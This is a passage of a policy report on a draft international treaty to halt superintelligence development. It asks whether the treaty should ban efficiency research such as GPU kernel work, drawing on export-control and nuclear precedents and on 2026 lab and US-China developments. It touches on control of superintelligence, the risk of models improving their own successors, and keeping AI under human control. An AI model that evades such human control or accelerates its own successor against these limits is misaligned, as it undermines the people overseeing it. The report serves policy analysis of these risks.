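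They also admit that a government could abuse the power to centralise AI hardware, monitor training and track researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. They think that between one and ten people would probably control a superintelligence that followed orders, and that this might give them unrivalled power. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency.

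This reply compares the whole treaty with no treaty, so it does not show that each part of the surveillance is worth having. Watching large data centres requires little intrusion into private life, because they are easy to see and use a lot of power. Finding one engineer who tunes kernels on a single GPU would require far closer surveillance and would prevent at most a one-time doubling of speed. A government could accept the argument for the treaty and still leave kernels out of it.

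A third objection is unequal access. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, which decides by consensus. Every country would have a representative in the division that defines restricted research, but the council could overrule it. Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects who leads in AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They would also let countries that accept monitoring keep using their chips. According to MIRI, 16 H100s is about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster, so most academic groups could continue without declaring anything. Japan and the EU would still have no vote on a rule that affects their software.

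Others would prefer to wait until AI is clearly dangerous. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. Chips would also have spread further by then.

### What earlier controls on shared technology show

**Intrusion software.** In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". They wanted to restrict spyware that companies were selling to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections, and that extracts data or changes how a program runs. Exporters would need licences for tools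 that create, deliver or control it, and for the know-how to develop it.

Security researchers use the same techniques to find and repair flaws. When the US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015, it received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands of export licences. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that year, partly because of the legal uncertainty. The department shelved its draft and went back to negotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted know-how that people share to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The US version took effect only in March 2022.

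Even for software with a distinctive function, officials took four years to correct a definition that covered the wrong people. A definition of restricted kernels would probably go through the same process. But the Wassenaar controls apply only to exports, so researchers could still do the work at home, while Article VIII would ban prohibited research everywhere. China, whose participation an AI treaty would need, does not belong to Wassenaar. The correction also relied on a visible difference between reporting a flaw to its maker and selling spyware. There is no such difference between work on GEMM for AI and work on GEMM for other uses.

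**Supercomputers.** During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated export controls on computers and semiconductors through a committee called CoCom. The United States kept its own limits afterwards. In October 1995 it required licences to sell computers above 2,000 million theoretical operations a second to military buyers in countries such as China and Russia. By January 2002 it had raised the limit for those countries to 190,000 million because ordinary computers kept catching up. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer as a supercomputer under the export rules.

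That limit had to double about every year to avoid covering office equipment. An AI treaty's limits would instead have to fall as algorithms improved, until they covered office equipment.

Refusing to sell can also encourage a rival to build its own. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-made processors, replaced it as the fastest. China had started designing those processors earlier, so the refusal cannot be the only cause, but it strengthened the case for them. The comparison is weaker for a treaty that China helps to write, since China would not be the target, but it still applies to countries that stay out. Officials also cannot count copies of a kernel or check where they went, as they could with computers.

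Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency and receive access to peaceful technology. Nearly every country has joined. The draft AI treaty offers a similar bargain, in which members that accept monitoring could keep running AI chips and do research on specific applications.

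Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. Most reactors use uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent. A matrix kernel has no comparable measure to separate AI from other uses. Even though enrichment can be measured, Iran and the United States have argued for two decades about whether Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a right to enrich uranium. The treaty's inspections concentrate on nuclear material and leave most nuclear physics research open.

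Whether governments accept an AI treaty depends as much on their belief in the danger as on the treaty's terms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that countries accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because their leaders believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at a third or more. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate an AI treaty would feel similarly about AI. If they did not, they would care more about sovereignty and being able to leave the treaty.

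A country that left a treaty restricting kernel research could resume the work the same day, because it would already have the engineers and the code. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. For an AI treaty, MIRI proposes 12 months, during which the treaty's council could try to keep the departing country from building a superintelligence. Finke recommends four months, based partly on how quickly a company has built a very large data centre.

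### Where laboratories and researchers stand

Scientists have accepted limits on their own work before. In 1975, at the Asilomar conference in California, biologists agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. They were worried about their own experiments and could recognise the dangerous ones. An engineer who speeds up a weather model has no similar reason to think her work is dangerous.

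In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The statement is a few lines long and does not mention efficiency research. Its signatories may disagree about whether the prohibition should cover training methods, let alone kernels.

Since then, the companies have begun to talk about slowing down. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to slow the rate at which they improve AI's capabilities. He went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists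 them:

- mandatory risk assessments, including before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally;
- mandatory testing and audits, with power for the authorities to block a model;
- independent evaluators inside companies, with access close to an employee's;
- a waiting period of roughly 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successor;
- safety standards that rise with a model's abilities.

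None of the five restricts efficiency research by name, but the waiting period would affect it indirectly, because new models can write kernels. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version, in which it does not use a newly trained frontier model for research meant to improve the next generation. A faster matrix kernel would presumably count as such research only if Anthropic wrote it for the next training run, so whether the rule applies depends on the work's declared purpose. Older models could still write kernels during the waiting period.

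Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects have continued and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If efficiency triples each year, six weeks of progress would make each operation in the January run worth about 14 per cent more than in November. A pause in large training runs therefore loses some of its effect if research continues, as Scher and colleagues argue.

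Staff changes may matter more. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others. Inference teams try to run trained models quickly and cheaply, so some of these people probably worked on kernels. Moving them would reduce efficiency research at one company without any rule against it.

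Amodei thinks a complete stop or pause is neither feasible nor desirable. UA.News reports that a few hours after his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Their proposal does not restrict how cheaply a company may reach the permitted level.

Companies that sell AI also have reasons to prefer some limits over others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the idea of slowing down but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slower pace. The objection also applies to efficiency research, since cheaper training and inference raise profits and companies are therefore unlikely to volunteer to stop this work.

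### Where governments stand

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said the talks would cover AI's risks and benefits.

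The topics have since become more specific. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same report, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A day later Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that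 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The agreed subjects are incidents, testing and human control, and they do not include research into cheaper training. A promise about military decisions would not affect kernels, since it concerns how armed forces use finished systems.

The US and Chinese governments are moving further apart on chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Sellers now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, though US-based companies are exempt. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

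The chip rules make efficiency more valuable to China, because a country with fewer chips has to get more from each one, as DeepSeek did with its H800s. China would have good reason to reject a ban on efficiency research while those rules stayed in force. Under the draft treaty, members would normally approve sales of AI chips to each other, so China could gain access to chips in return for accepting the ban. The United States would have to reverse its current policy to offer that.

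American officials might worry that China would overtake the United States if American companies did less efficiency research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this risk is smaller than many people think. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. These laboratories learn from the outputs of American models and adopt efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved. An American restriction would slow the supply of those gains, but it would not stop China's own state-supported efficiency work, which has already produced DeepSeek's kernels and Huawei's compilers.

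MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its treaty in one step. It suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips and research at home. In a second stage, they would open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs. They would sign a treaty that also restricts research only after negotiating and testing verifiable limits on training. The incident channel agreed in September resembles part of the second stage.
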